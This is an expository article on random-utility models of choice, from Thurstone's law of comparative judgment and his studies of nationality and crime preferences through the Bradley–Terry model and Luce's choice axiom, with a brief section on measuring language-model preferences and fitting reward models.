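# Random-utility models of choice, from Thurstone's comparative judgment to the measurement of machine preferences

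## What a random-utility model says about a choice

A random-utility model is a statistical model of how someone chooses between options. It gives each option a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it, which varies by chance from one occasion to the next. The chooser takes the option with the highest utility at that moment. The chooser can therefore answer the same question differently on different days, and how often they pick one option over another is evidence of how far apart the two options' utilities are on average.

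The idea comes from psychology, where Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) described it as a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. Economists took it up around 1960. Daniel McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) surveyed their use of it for decisions in which people pick one item from a short list, such as an occupation, a brand of household goods, or a way of getting to the shops. More recently, researchers have fitted the same models to the answers of large language models.

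Suppose someone chooses between A and B ten times under identical conditions and picks A eight times. An ordinary utility function assigns each option a fixed number, and the chooser takes the option with the larger one. Unless the numbers are equal, she should therefore pick the same option all ten times. Equal numbers would allow an 8–2 split, but they would allow a 2–8 split just as readily. Dismissing the two B choices as mistakes and recording only that she prefers A would lose information, because someone who picks A eight times in ten seems to differ from someone who picks it every time, and fixed numbers can't represent that difference.

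### From utilities to probabilities

The random-utility model makes room for it by splitting each option's utility into two parts:

U(i) = v(i) + e(i)

Here v(i) is the mean utility of option i, the fixed part, which the analyst tries to estimate. The second part, e(i), is the noise, which takes a new value on each occasion. The chooser picks i over j when U(i) is greater than U(j). Written out, that condition is v(i) + e(i) > v(j) + e(j), and moving the terms around gives

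e(j) − e(i) < v(i) − v(j).

Everything on the left varies by chance and everything on the right stays fixed. The probability of choosing i is therefore the probability that a chance quantity, the difference between the two noises, falls below a fixed value. Call the curve that gives this probability F. Then

P(i over j) = F(v(i) − v(j)).

The link function F turns a difference in mean utility into a choice probability. If the noise favours neither option, F equals one half when the two mean utilities are equal and rises towards 1 as the mean utility of i increases relative to that of the other option.

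Only the difference between mean utilities enters the formula, so adding 100 to all of them doesn't change the choice probabilities. Using a single F for every pair is a fairly strong assumption about the noise, since it means no pair of options is harder to compare than any other pair with the same gap. The model also leaves out "equal" as an answer, because an exact tie has probability zero when the noise varies continuously. This suits Thurstone's method, in which the observer had to answer "better" or "worse".

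We can calculate the gap between A and B for the chooser who took A eight times in ten if we assume that the noise in each option is independent and normally distributed. We set its standard deviation, called the option's dispersion, to 1. The difference between the two noises then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Because 80% of a normal distribution lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above its mean, the gap must be 0.84 × 1.41, or about 1.19 dispersions. A gap of 1 dispersion gives a 76% probability of choosing A, and a gap of 3 gives 98%.

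The 1.19 is only a rough estimate because it comes from ten trials. With eight picks of A out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability of choosing A runs from about 44% to 97%. At the low end, B would be slightly preferred.

### Where the noise comes from

Researchers have interpreted the noise term in at least three ways, and the meaning of the mean utilities depends on the interpretation.

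Thurstone attributed the noise to the observer. He started from the observation that a person judging the same pair twice "is not consistent in his comparative judgments from one occasion to the next". Someone in a generous mood, for example, may see more excellence in a handwriting specimen than she usually does. He declined to say whether the underlying process was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, because the measurement did not depend on it. On this reading, v(A) is the centre of one person's shifting evaluation of A, and in principle the researcher needs only that person's repeated judgments. Thurstone had in mind several hundred for each pair.

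Thurstone soon tried a quicker method. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), he gave 239 Chicago undergraduates a list of all 210 pairings of 21 nationalities and races and told them to underline the one in each pair they would rather associate with, guessing if they had to. Each student judged each pair once, apart from a few repeats, so the resulting shares are proportions of students. For example, 89.8% preferred Americans to Englishmen. Thurstone then fitted the simplest version of his model, with a normal curve and equal dispersions, and computed the expected share for each pair. The computed and observed shares differed by 0.03 on average.

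Data like these can arise even if nobody's preferences fluctuate. If 80 of 100 people always prefer A, the other 20 always prefer B, and each is asked once, A wins 80% of the comparisons, the same figure that a single person with fluctuating preferences could produce. McFadden called one person who draws a fresh utility function at each choice "formally equivalent" to an experimenter who draws a fresh person each time, each with a fixed utility function. He thought the equivalence would appeal to economists, because in the population version every individual is a consistent textbook maximizer and all the randomness lies in which person is drawn. McFadden later recalled in Access Magazine how this led to a theory of demand. As the cost of an option changes, the point in the distribution of tastes at which people switch between it and something else moves, and so does the share of people who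 choose it.

A researcher can separate these two readings by asking the same people again. People with fixed preferences would all repeat their first answer, whereas if each person independently picked A with probability 0.8 every time, only 68% would give the same answer twice (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). Thurstone repeated 21 of his pairs to check how reliable the shares were, and the shares for the two versions of a pair differed by 0.019 on average, a net shift of four or five students out of 239. Fixed preferences with no slips would have produced no shift, so his "population" noise must have included at least a little noise within individuals.

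*Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), a paper in economic theory, calls these two readings interpersonal and intrapersonal. It ties the intrapersonal reading to a person's choices across different contexts, which is broader than Thurstone's mood. A change in the question's wording can then also be a source of noise.

On the remaining reading, the noise comes from what the analyst doesn't know. Suppose a transport planner knows the fare and travel time of the bus and the car, and knows that a certain commuter usually takes the bus. On Tuesdays she drives because she collects a child from school. This one commuter follows a fixed rule, but her choices look random to anyone who doesn't know about the school pick-up. This is the usual interpretation in applied economics, and it owes a lot to McFadden. *A step-by-step guide to design, implement, and analyze a discrete choice experiment* (2020)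 follows him in splitting utility into a part computed from the recorded features of each option and an "unobserved component". On this reading, mean utility v depends on what the analyst has measured. If the planner adds school pick-ups to the data, part of the noise moves into v, even though the commuter hasn't changed.

The same equation covers all of these cases, so it is easy to interpret a result from one as if it came from another. Thurstone suggested that a second group of students would be more "tolerant of national differences" if it produced a narrower range of scale values, with shares closer to 50%. That makes sense for a single fluctuating chooser, since a share near 50% means she barely favours either option. In a group, though, a 50% share can also come from two halves with strong and opposite prejudices. In a milder case from Thurstone's own data, the model fitted worst on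 the comparisons involving Jews, with an average error of 0.06. Jewish students made up 15% of the group and prejudice against them was common among the others, so he suspected that attitudes might have two peaks instead of one, in which case the mean could fall where few students' attitudes lay.

A good fit also does not establish that the individuals have stable preferences to average. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, proved that a population in which nobody maximizes a preference can generate choices that fit a random-utility model if and only if the preferences in that model are sufficiently uncorrelated. For example, suppose half of a group picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, and the other half makes the opposite choices. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if the three options had equal mean utilities, yet no member's choices rank the options from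 best to worst.

Real data probably mix all of these sources. *Dissecting the random component of utility*, a review, takes this view and treats differences between people as only one component of the variability that an analyst fails to observe. The evidence it surveys also suggests that the size of the noise is unlikely to be constant, either between people or within one person. This matters when comparing two choosers. If one picks an option 60% of the time and the other picks it 80% of the time, the lower share can reflect a smaller gap in mean utility or more noise.

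### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Economists usually treat utility as ordinal, meaning that the numbers only rank the options. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the utilities 3, 2, 1 describe her preferences as well as 100, 2, 1 do, and it makes no sense to ask whether she prefers A to B by more than she prefers B to C. Cardinal utility is a stronger notion because the sizes of the gaps are also meaningful. If she always makes the same choice between any two options, we can learn only the order from her choices.

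Choice frequencies seem to supply more than the order alone can. Suppose our chooser picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. With the normal curve from before, the gaps are 1.19 and 0.36 dispersions, so A is more than three times as far above B as B is above C. We can check these gaps against her choices between A and C. They add up to 1.55, which implies that she should pick A over C about 86% of the time. If she does so only 65% of the time, the gaps do not describe her choices. Thurstone ran this sort of test on 210 pairs at once when he compared computed and observed shares.

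However, the utility gaps are in units of noise. If someone always takes $101 over $100, the model would assign an enormous difference in utility to the two sums, even though her choices show only that she makes no mistakes about which is larger. The gaps also depend on the assumed shape of F. The cardinal information is therefore valid only to the extent that the assumptions about noise hold, and even then it may not measure how much the chooser cares.

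### Stated and revealed preference

A revealed preference is one that an analyst infers from people's choices, without asking them to describe what they want. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021) gives the ambitious version of this approach, in which an analyst can recover the distribution of preferences in a population solely from how often people choose each option from different menus, if random utility describes their behaviour well.

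Applied researchers instead call preferences revealed when they come from choices with consequences, such as buying a train ticket, and stated when they come from answers to hypothetical questions. Thurstone's students stated their preferences, since they didn't have to spend time with people of the nationality they underlined. Respondents also state their preferences in a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people choose between invented options with listed features.

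Observed choices and survey answers have different weaknesses. A traveller who never takes the tram may dislike it or may not know that it exists. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* tries to address this problem by letting both preferences and the set of options a person considers vary. A survey question mostly avoids the problem by showing the respondent both options, but respondents don't have to act on their answers. Mean utilities fitted to stated choices therefore summarize what people answer, and showing that they act the same way takes separate evidence.

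### Language models as choosers

A researcher can put such questions to a language model by describing two outcomes in text, asking which one it prefers, and repeating the question many times, perhaps with the order or wording changed. The share of answers for each outcome then takes the place of the eight out of ten, and the fitted mean utilities describe the language model's choices.

These are stated choices, which differ from a reward model even though the mathematics is much the same. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots. As Cai and Zheng (2026) describe it in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, developers collect people's preferences between responses, assume that the aggregate preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model (a model of paired choices with a logistic link function), and fit a single score for each response.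 The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

In that procedure, the people are the choosers and the language model's answers are the options. The score is a mean utility on the population reading, and Cai and Zheng object that no single score can capture the full diversity of human preferences. If a polite refusal gets a high score, the raters tended to like polite refusals. The score does not measure what the language model itself would pick if asked to choose between two outcomes, though training on the score may well influence that choice.

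## Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone came to the problem while teaching psychophysics at the University of Chicago. Psychophysics is the study of how perceived quantities such as heaviness depend on physical ones such as weight. In a typical exercise, a student lifted two cylinders and reported which felt heavier. Thurstone recalled in *The Measurement of Value*, a 1959 collection of his papers, that he found it more interesting to ask which of two nationalities a student would rather associate with, or which of two offences seemed more serious. The answers gave him a table of percentages but no theory to explain them. He wanted an equation that could reconstruct any percentages erased from the table, and finding it took him many months.

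### Measuring without a physical scale

Psychophysics already had two well-known laws, but both require a physical measurement. Weber's law describes how easily people confuse two stimuli. Suppose someone can tell 110 grams from 100 grams in 75% of attempts. According to the law, she can also tell 220 grams from 200 grams in 75% of attempts, because the ratio between the weights is the same. Fechner's law describes how strong a stimulus seems:

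S = K log R

Here R is the physical magnitude, S is the strength of the sensation and K is a constant. Each doubling of the weight therefore adds the same amount to how heavy it feels.

The excellence of handwriting has no physical magnitude to measure, but educational psychologists such as Edward Thorndike had built scales for it on the principle that differences are equal if people notice them equally often. If 75% of judges put specimen B above A, and 75% put C above B, then B is as far above A on the scale as C is above B. Psychophysicists relied on much the same idea when they used the just noticeable difference as a unit, since in practice they defined it as the difference that people detect 75% of the time.

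Thurstone kept the paired comparisons and the idea that people confuse two things more often the closer together they seem, but he left out R. Without R, no answer is correct or incorrect, as he explained in *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927), and the data are the shares of judgments that go each way. He also needed a new unit, because a just noticeable difference is expressed in grams or another physical unit. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement* (1927), he proposed using the dispersion of one chosen item.

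Thurstone departed from Thorndike's principle mainly by letting each item have its own dispersion. He showed why this matters in *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927), which he later considered his best contribution to psychology. He invented a series of six stimuli, each about 10% larger than the one before, whose perceived magnitude rises with the square of their physical magnitude. The perceived gaps widen from 21 units between the first two stimuli to 44 units between the last two. He also let the dispersions grow, from 20 to about 52, so that people would still distinguish each stimulus from the next 75% of the time, as Weber's law requires. An investigator who trusted Thorndike's principle would conclude that the six stimuli were evenly spaced. Fechner's law predicts even spacing for steps of equal ratio, so the investigator would think he had confirmed the law, even though it is false for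 this series.

### Deriving the law

Thurstone used the deliberately vague term "discriminal process" for whatever happens in a person when she perceives an item and reacts to its quality. We can think of it as her momentary impression of the item, which corresponds to U(i). Her most frequent impression defines the item's scale value S, the counterpart of the mean utility.

Thurstone called the noise in a judge's impression of an item the discriminal deviation, and its standard deviation, σ, the discriminal dispersion. Ambiguous items have a large dispersion, and his example was a specimen of beautiful but unusual handwriting, perhaps in a foreign language.

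When an observer compares items 1 and 2, the discriminal difference is her impression of item 1 minus her impression of item 2, and its sign determines her answer. Thurstone suspected that this rule was not quite right for very small differences, but he thought the effect was minor and ignored it.

Suppose the two impressions follow a joint normal distribution. Their difference is then also normal. Its mean is S1 − S2, and its variance is

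σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2,

where r is the correlation between the two deviations in the same judgment. The last term reflects the fact that a shift common to both impressions cancels out when we subtract one from the other. If a generous mood makes both specimens look slightly better by the same amount, the comparison between them doesn't change.

Let p be the share of judgments that item 1 wins, and let x12 be the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction p of the distribution below it. For shares of 50%, 80% and 20%, x12 is 0, 0.84 and −0.84. Item 1 wins with probability p only if the mean difference lies x12 standard deviations above zero, so

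S1 − S2 = x12 √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2).

This is the law of comparative judgment. The square root can change the result considerably. The gap of 1.19 for the chooser who picked A eight times in ten assumed dispersions of 1 and an r of zero. With the same dispersions, that 80% implies a gap of 0.84 when r is 0.5 and 1.46 when r is −0.5.

### The five cases

One pair of items gives one equation with five unknowns: two scale values, two dispersions and r. Adding items helps because n items give n(n − 1)/2 equations, one per pair, while each new item adds only one scale value and one dispersion. The investigator can also set one item's scale value to zero and use its dispersion as the unit, which leaves 2n − 2 unknowns plus any correlations the model allows.

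Thurstone distinguished five cases by how much the investigator assumes. Case I applies the full equation to one observer who judges every pair many times. If each pair had its own correlation, every new equation would add a new unknown, and the problem would have no solution however many items there were. Thurstone therefore assumed that the correlation r is the same for all pairs, which gives 2n − 1 unknowns for n items. Four items give seven unknowns but only six equations, so the method needs at least five items, which give nine unknowns and ten equations.

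In Case II, each member of a group judges each pair once. The equation is unchanged, but the impressions must follow a normal distribution across people. Thurstone considered this assumption safe "if the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about the specimens.

Case III sets r to zero. Thurstone thought that moods raise r because they affect both impressions in the same direction, while contrast lowers it because an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse. He thought contrast was slight for complex items such as handwriting and children's drawings, and he considered r = 0 a safe assumption for them. His advice about simpler items is harder to follow, because he expected r to be low in very homogeneous series unless contrast occurred, but also thought contrast was probably strongest in such series.

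Case IV is a shortcut for calculation by hand. The sum σ1² + σ2² equals ½(σ1 + σ2)² + ½(σ1 − σ2)². If the dispersions are similar, the second term is small, and dropping it turns the square root of the sum into 0.707(σ1 + σ2). The equation then contains no squares or roots of the unknowns. Thurstone preferred to use Case IV when one dispersion exceeds the other by no more than about half. Even at that limit, the approximate square root is only 2% too low.

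Case V assumes that all the dispersions are equal. Thurstone recognised it as the unstated theory behind Thorndike's scales and recommended it for "rather coarse scaling". He also warned against assuming equal dispersions without testing whether they are equal.

| Case | What it assumes | Equation | Unknowns | Fewest items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One observer; the same r for every pair | S1 − S2 = x12 √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2) | 2n − 1 | 5 |
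| II | A group, with impressions normal across its members | As in Case I | 2n − 1 | 5 |
| III | r = 0 | S1 − S2 = x12 √(σ1² + σ2²) | 2n − 2 | 4 |
| IV | r = 0; similar dispersions | S1 − S2 = 0.707 x12 (σ1 + σ2) | 2n − 2 | 4 |
| V | r = 0; equal dispersions | S1 − S2 = 1.414 x12 | n − 1 | 2 |

Case III needs at least four items, which give six equations for six unknowns and leave no extra equations to test the model. Thirteen items give 78 equations for 24 unknowns. Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee that they determine every unknown. For example, if all the dispersions are equal, the square root in Case I has the same value for every pair whatever r is, so changing r has the same effect as changing the unit.

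Thurstone compared Case III with Case V in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932). He asked 250 pupils at a Chicago high school to choose between 13 nationalities and races in all 78 pairings. He then compared the computed shares with the observed ones for each case, as he had in his 1928 study. Under Case V, for instance, the computed share of pupils preferring Canadians to Spaniards was 82.5%, and the observed share was 79.9%. The average error over all pairs was 3.6 percentage points under Case V and 2.5 under Case III.

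Case III has twelve more unknowns to adjust, so it would probably have fitted somewhat better even if the dispersions were equal. Still, 2.5 points is a small error, since in a sample of 250 an observed share differs from the true one by about 2 to 2.5 points on average through chance alone when the true share is between 50% and 80%.

The largest dispersion by far was for Jews, and Thurstone concluded that attitudes towards them varied more than attitudes towards any other group. He cautioned that his estimates were rough, and his method assumed that the dispersions did not differ greatly. *A Solution for Case III of the Law of Comparative Judgment* (Burros and Gibson, 1954) removed that assumption.

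### When equal shares hide unequal distances

Thurstone's clearest argument for separate dispersions is an example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927). Three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, become progressively harder to judge. Each has 1.5 times the dispersion of the one before, so if A's dispersion is 1, B's is 1.5 and C's is 2.25. B lies above A by A's dispersion, a distance of 1, and C lies above B by B's dispersion, a distance of 1.5.

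With r = 0, the difference between A and B has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.5²), or 1.80. The distance of 1 is therefore 0.555 standard deviations, and B beats A in 71% of judgments. The difference between B and C has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 2.25²), or 2.70. The distance of 1.5 is again 0.555 standard deviations, so C also beats B in 71% of judgments. Judges notice both differences equally often, although the distance from B to C is 50% larger than the distance from A to B.

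Equal distances can also produce different choice proportions. Suppose B and C both lie 2 units above A, A and B have dispersions of 1, and C has a dispersion of 3. B then beats A 92% of the time, but C beats A only 74% of the time.

An investigator applying Case V to the first example would place A, B and C at equal intervals and might never discover the mistake. Case V implies that C beats A in 87% of judgments, but the true figure is about 84.5%. With 266 judges, the standard error of this share is about 2.2 points, roughly the size of the discrepancy. A model can therefore reproduce the observed shares well while getting the relative distances badly wrong. More items and more judgments make such errors easier to detect.

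### Is the normal curve a definition or an assumption?

The derivation relies on a normal distribution, but Thurstone claimed that this "involves no assumption of a normal distribution or of anything else". He reasoned that the psychological scale does not exist until someone constructs it, so the investigator can space it to make impressions of an item normally distributed by definition.

For a single item, we can choose a scale on which the impressions form a bell curve. Suppose the impressions of specimen A are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on some provisional scale. If we stretch both ends of the scale and leave the middle roughly as it is, the even spread becomes a bell curve. We can do the same with any continuous distribution.

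A spacing of the scale that makes one item's impressions normal may not do the same for a second item. Suppose specimen A's impressions end at 1, while specimen B's are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so to make A normal we have to stretch the region just below 1 out to infinity. This leaves no room for the half of B's impressions that lie above 1, so no spacing makes both A and B normal. The claim that a single spacing works for many items is therefore empirical and could be false.

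Thurstone conceded as much in the summary of the same paper, writing that his definition "can be experimentally and objectively tested" and that he had adopted the normal curve without proof because its results agreed closely with the data. He was more careful from the start in *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, where he acknowledged one assumption, that all the items in a series have the same form of distribution. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, he listed normality among his assumptions and reported that it had failed for certain stimuli.

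His test was to measure the gap between two items several times, using a different third item as the standard each time. The gap should always be the same. Suppose the dispersions are equal and that A beats K 80% of the time while B beats K 60% of the time. The corresponding values of x are 0.84 and 0.25, so the gap is 0.59. If A beats another standard, L, 90% of the time, x for that pair is 1.28. B's value against L should be 0.59 lower, so B should beat L about 76% of the time. Plotting A's values of x against B's for many standards should give a straight line with a slope of 1. A straight line with a different slope would suggest that the dispersions differ.

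Contrary to what Thurstone thought, a straight line would not prove that the impressions were normally distributed, because a curve very close to the normal one would also produce a line that looks straight. The investigator also cannot observe anyone's impression of a single item, since each answer depends on the difference between two impressions.

The assumption of normality is even less plausible for a group. In his later retrospect, Thurstone doubted that anyone could expect preferences for artichokes, oysters or corn bread to be normally distributed. The distribution of such tastes can easily have two peaks. By then he was working on a method that assumed only that one person's repeated judgments vary normally and left the distribution across people to be discovered. He did not think Case I, which uses many repeated judgments from one observer, was feasible in most practical situations.

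### The seriousness of crimes

Thurstone first applied the law to social values in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927). He gave 266 students at the University of Chicago a list of all 171 pairings of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, and asked them to underline the more serious one in each pair. A preliminary trial had shown that some students didn't know all the terms, so he supplied definitions. He wanted to measure how serious the offences seemed to the students, and he acknowledged that the students might be quite wrong about the actual harm.

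Vagrancy ranked as the least serious offence and rape as the most serious. All four sex offences ranked above all the property offences. But when the students compared homicide and rape directly, 56% considered homicide worse. The scale reversed that order because each offence's scale value depended on its comparisons with all the others. Thurstone thought the reversal might be due to chance.

To keep the arithmetic manageable, he computed the scale values as if all the dispersions were equal. He then used those values to estimate a separate dispersion for each offence, a compromise that he admitted was theoretically unsatisfactory. The separate dispersions improved the fit for seduction and forgery, whose scale values were 2.27 and 1.56 and whose dispersions were 0.44 and 0.61. The gap of 0.71 divided by √(0.44² + 0.61²) is 0.94, which implies that 83% of students should consider seduction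 worse. The observed figure was 82%, whereas equal dispersions would have implied 76%.

Other pairs fitted less well, with some errors of 6 or 7 points and a few of 8 or 9. With 266 students, the standard error of a share near 50% is about 3 points, so several errors of 6 points are unsurprising among 171 pairs, but errors of 9 points should be rare. Thurstone thought the fit was as close as one could expect from a sample of that size. He was more worried about "a weak point" in his argument, the use of a group's judgments in place of one person's repeated judgments.

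A close fit can also be weak evidence for the model. In the notes to a program that computes Thurstone scales, Revelle applies the method to 100 random rankings and gets a practically perfect fit, "even though the data are meaningless". In random rankings every share is near 50%, which the model can easily reproduce by giving all the items almost the same scale value. The crimes study was a harder test because many of its shares were far from 50%.

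About 70 years later, Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the same pairs and definitions to 260 college students. The new scale values correlated 0.51 with Thurstone's, so one set accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the other, though Stone considered the similarity remarkable. Bootlegging was the clearest outlier, because the students of 1927, living under Prohibition, took it more seriously. The scale evidently describes the views of a particular group at a particular time.

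### Children before and after a film

Thurstone also used the method to measure a change in attitude. For *Influence of Motion Pictures on Children's Attitudes* (1931), 240 children in Mendota, Illinois, compared 13 kinds of offender, including the pickpocket, the drunkard and the gambler. In each of the 78 pairs, they underlined the offender they thought deserved the more severe punishment. A week later they received free tickets to *Street of Chance*, a film about a gambler, and the next morning they filled in the same form again.

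Thurstone applied Case V to both sets of answers. The scale values for twelve of the offenders hardly changed, but the children now considered the gambler a much more serious offender. Thurstone had picked the film partly because he thought its interesting main character might make them more lenient. He added that many of the children probably knew little about high-stakes gambling before they saw the film. The film may therefore have changed what they understood by "gambler" as well as how harshly they judged one.

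The range of the second set of scale values was also slightly narrower, at 0.95 times the original. Thurstone attributed this to boredom. A bored child underlines more carelessly, and the extra noise makes the gaps look smaller. He stretched the second set to compensate before comparing it with the first. In his 1928 study, he had instead attributed a narrower range to tolerance. We cannot tell from the shares alone which explanation is right, and the adjustment depends on his assumption that the children's underlying views had not moved closer together.

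The study had no control group that filled in the form twice without seeing a film. In a companion experiment that partly makes up for this, 254 children in Princeton, Illinois, completed the same form before and after *Hide Out*, a film about a college bootlegger, and none of the 13 scale values shifted noticeably. Answering twice therefore does not seem enough to make children judge gambling more harshly. As Thurstone acknowledged, some of the Mendota children may still have guessed why they were getting free tickets. The second test was also given the morning after the film, so it can only show a short-term effect.

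Peterson and Thurstone described a similar experiment in *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children* (1933). They asked 133 children in Genoa, Illinois, to compare 15 nationalities before and after seeing the film *Four Sons*. The Germans gained votes in all 14 of their pairings. As an independent check that involved no paired comparisons, the children also marked which statements about Germans they agreed with on a questionnaire, and these answers became more favourable too.

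Linacre (2002), in *Thurstone Case 5, Rasch, DTF and DIF*, reanalysed the *Street of Chance* data with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses a logistic curve. The shift in "gambler" was again much larger than chance would explain, and the new scale values fell almost on a straight line when plotted against Thurstone's. The two curves produced nearly the same scale for these data, although Thurstone had believed that only one form of distribution could give consistent results.

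## What the noise is assumed to be

Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley–Terry model differ in the shape they assume for the noise. Both assume that the noise has the same spread for every option, that the noise in one option is independent of the noise in the others, and that an option's mean utility stays the same from one question to the next. For choices between pairs, the shape of the noise usually matters less than these other three assumptions.

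### From Gumbel noise to the logistic curve

The logistic curve follows from noise with a Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential or extreme-value distribution. The probability that a standard Gumbel variable falls below x is

exp(−exp(−x)).

The distribution has a longer tail on the high side and a standard deviation of about 1.28. It arises as the approximate distribution of the largest of many independent draws from, for example, a normal distribution.

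We can derive the link function by giving each option an alarm clock that rings at a random time. Clock i rings at a constant rate w(i), so the probability that it is still silent at time t is exp(−w(i)t). If it rings at time T(i), then −log T(i) equals log w(i) plus a standard Gumbel variable. We can therefore set v(i) = log w(i) and treat −log T(i) as the utility U(i). The option whose clock rings first has the highest utility.

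Clock i rings at time t with density w(i) exp(−w(i)t), and clock j is still silent then with probability exp(−w(j)t). Multiplying these and integrating over all t gives

P(i over j) = w(i) / (w(i) + w(j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(i) − v(j)))).

The middle expression is the usual form of the Bradley–Terry model, and the one on the right is the logistic curve. If A has four times the weight of B, A wins 80% of the time. Extra clocks only add terms to the denominator, so when three options have weights of 4, 1 and 1, they are chosen 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6 of the time.

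### How different are the two curves?

The normal and logistic curves use different units, so we have to rescale one before comparing them. In this table, the gap is in standard deviations of the normal noise difference, and the logistic column applies the logistic curve to 1.7 times that gap.

| Gap | Normal link | Logistic link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.6% |
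| 1.5 | 93.3% | 92.8% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The curves never differ by more than about one percentage point. Yellott (1977) reports in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a similar comparison in 1959.

Data on a single pair can't distinguish the curves, because either curve can reproduce any share with a suitable gap. But if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the normal link implies that A beats C 95.4% of the time, and the logistic link implies 94.1%. Even if we knew the two 80% figures exactly, we would need about 1,200 judgments of A against C before the difference between the predictions reached two standard errors, and Thurstone's study of crimes had only 266 students.

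Less similar distributions are easier to tell apart. McFadden lists links based on the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, and on the uniform distribution. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the Cauchy link predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, and the uniform link predicts 100%. Exponential noise gives 92%. Yellott shows that, for pairs, exponential noise is equivalent to a threshold model that Dawkins proposed in 1969 for animal behaviour. Dawkins's model, Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley–Terry model all fitted Dawkins's large set of paired choices very well.

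The choice of curve matters more when one option almost always wins. If an option wins 99.5% of the time, the estimated gap is 2.6 standard deviations under the normal link but 3.1 under the rescaled logistic link. A few careless answers can therefore change the estimated gap by different amounts under the two curves.

### Luce's choice axiom

Luce arrived at the Bradley–Terry formula without mentioning noise. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), he proposed a rule, now known as Luce's choice axiom, about how choices from a large menu relate to choices from part of it. Let S be some of the options on menu T. The axiom requires that

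P(i from T) = P(any member of S from T) × P(i from S).

We can treat the chooser as if she first picks the group S and then chooses from it as she would if S were the whole menu.

Now let S contain only i and j. The axiom gives

P(i from T) = [P(i from T) + P(j from T)] × P(i over j),

and the same equation holds with i and j swapped. Dividing one equation by the other leaves

P(i from T) / P(j from T) = P(i over j) / P(j over i).

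The right-hand side does not depend on the menu, so the ratio between two options' shares stays the same whatever else is available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stata's *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation* gives an example in which people are twice as likely to drive as to walk. If a bus then takes 25% of trips, the property requires that driving fall to 50% and walking to 25%.

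We give one reference option a weight of 1 and set every other option's weight to its odds of being chosen over the reference. An option's probability of being chosen from any menu is then its weight divided by the total weight on that menu. The logarithms of the weights are the mean utilities. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. For longer menus, economists call it the multinomial logit model, while Cai and Zheng and others who work on language models call it Plackett–Luce.

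The axiom compares menus of different sizes, so an investigator who has data only on pairs can't test it directly. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, point out that the classical result for pairs relies instead on Luce's product rule, which requires the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. If A is chosen over B 80% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time, each has odds of 4 to 1, so the odds of A over C must be 16 to 1, or the 94.1% share given earlier.

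### Why it takes three options to identify the noise

Block and Marschak proved in 1960 that some random-utility model can reproduce any set of choices that satisfies Luce's axiom, but their proof did not construct the noise. Holman and Marley later showed that independent Gumbel noise produces such choices for menus of every size. Luce and Suppes reported this result in 1965 and conjectured that no other reasonable distribution would.

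Yellott showed which noise distributions satisfy Luce's choice axiom when each option's noise is independent and has the same distribution. For choices between pairs, the axiom holds whenever the difference between two noise terms is logistic, which is true of Gumbel noise and some other distributions. When the data also include choices from three or more options, the axiom holds if and only if the noise is Gumbel.

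Pairwise choices cannot distinguish Gumbel noise from flipped Gumbel noise, which has its longer tail on the low side. Flipping both noise terms reverses the sign of their difference, but that difference follows a logistic distribution, which is symmetric, so the link function stays the same. If options A, B and C have weights 4, 1 and 1, then under either kind of noise A beats each of the others 80% of the time, and B and C split evenly.

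The predictions differ when the chooser sees all three options. With ordinary Gumbel noise, the chooser picks A 4/6 of the time, or 66.7%. Flipped noise is equivalent to choosing the option whose clock rings last, with average waiting times of 4, 1 and 1. A's clock rings before B's with probability 1/5, before C's with probability 1/5, and before both with probability 1/9. It therefore rings last with probability 1 − 1/5 − 1/5 + 1/9, or 71.1%. A choice between two options depends on a single noise difference, but to be chosen from three, A must beat both B and C, and its own noise affects both comparisons.

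Normal noise is an exception, because Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference between two independent variables is normally distributed, each variable must be normal. So if the link is exactly normal and the noise is independent, the noise must be normal. Thurstone had simply assumed in 1927 that the noise was normal. Yellott conjectured that choices from three options would identify every other noise distribution too, but he later found a counterexample.

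The lopsided shape also affects choices of the worst option. With weights of 4, 1 and 1 and ordinary Gumbel noise, A has the lowest utility 6.7% of the time. Applying Luce's formula to the inverted weights, 1/4, 1 and 1, would make A the worst 11.1% of the time. Luce proved that no independent noise distribution of this kind satisfies his axiom for both best and worst choices, unless the chooser picks every option equally often. Yellott avoids the problem by letting the chooser reverse only the mean utilities, and not the noise, when she looks for the worst option.

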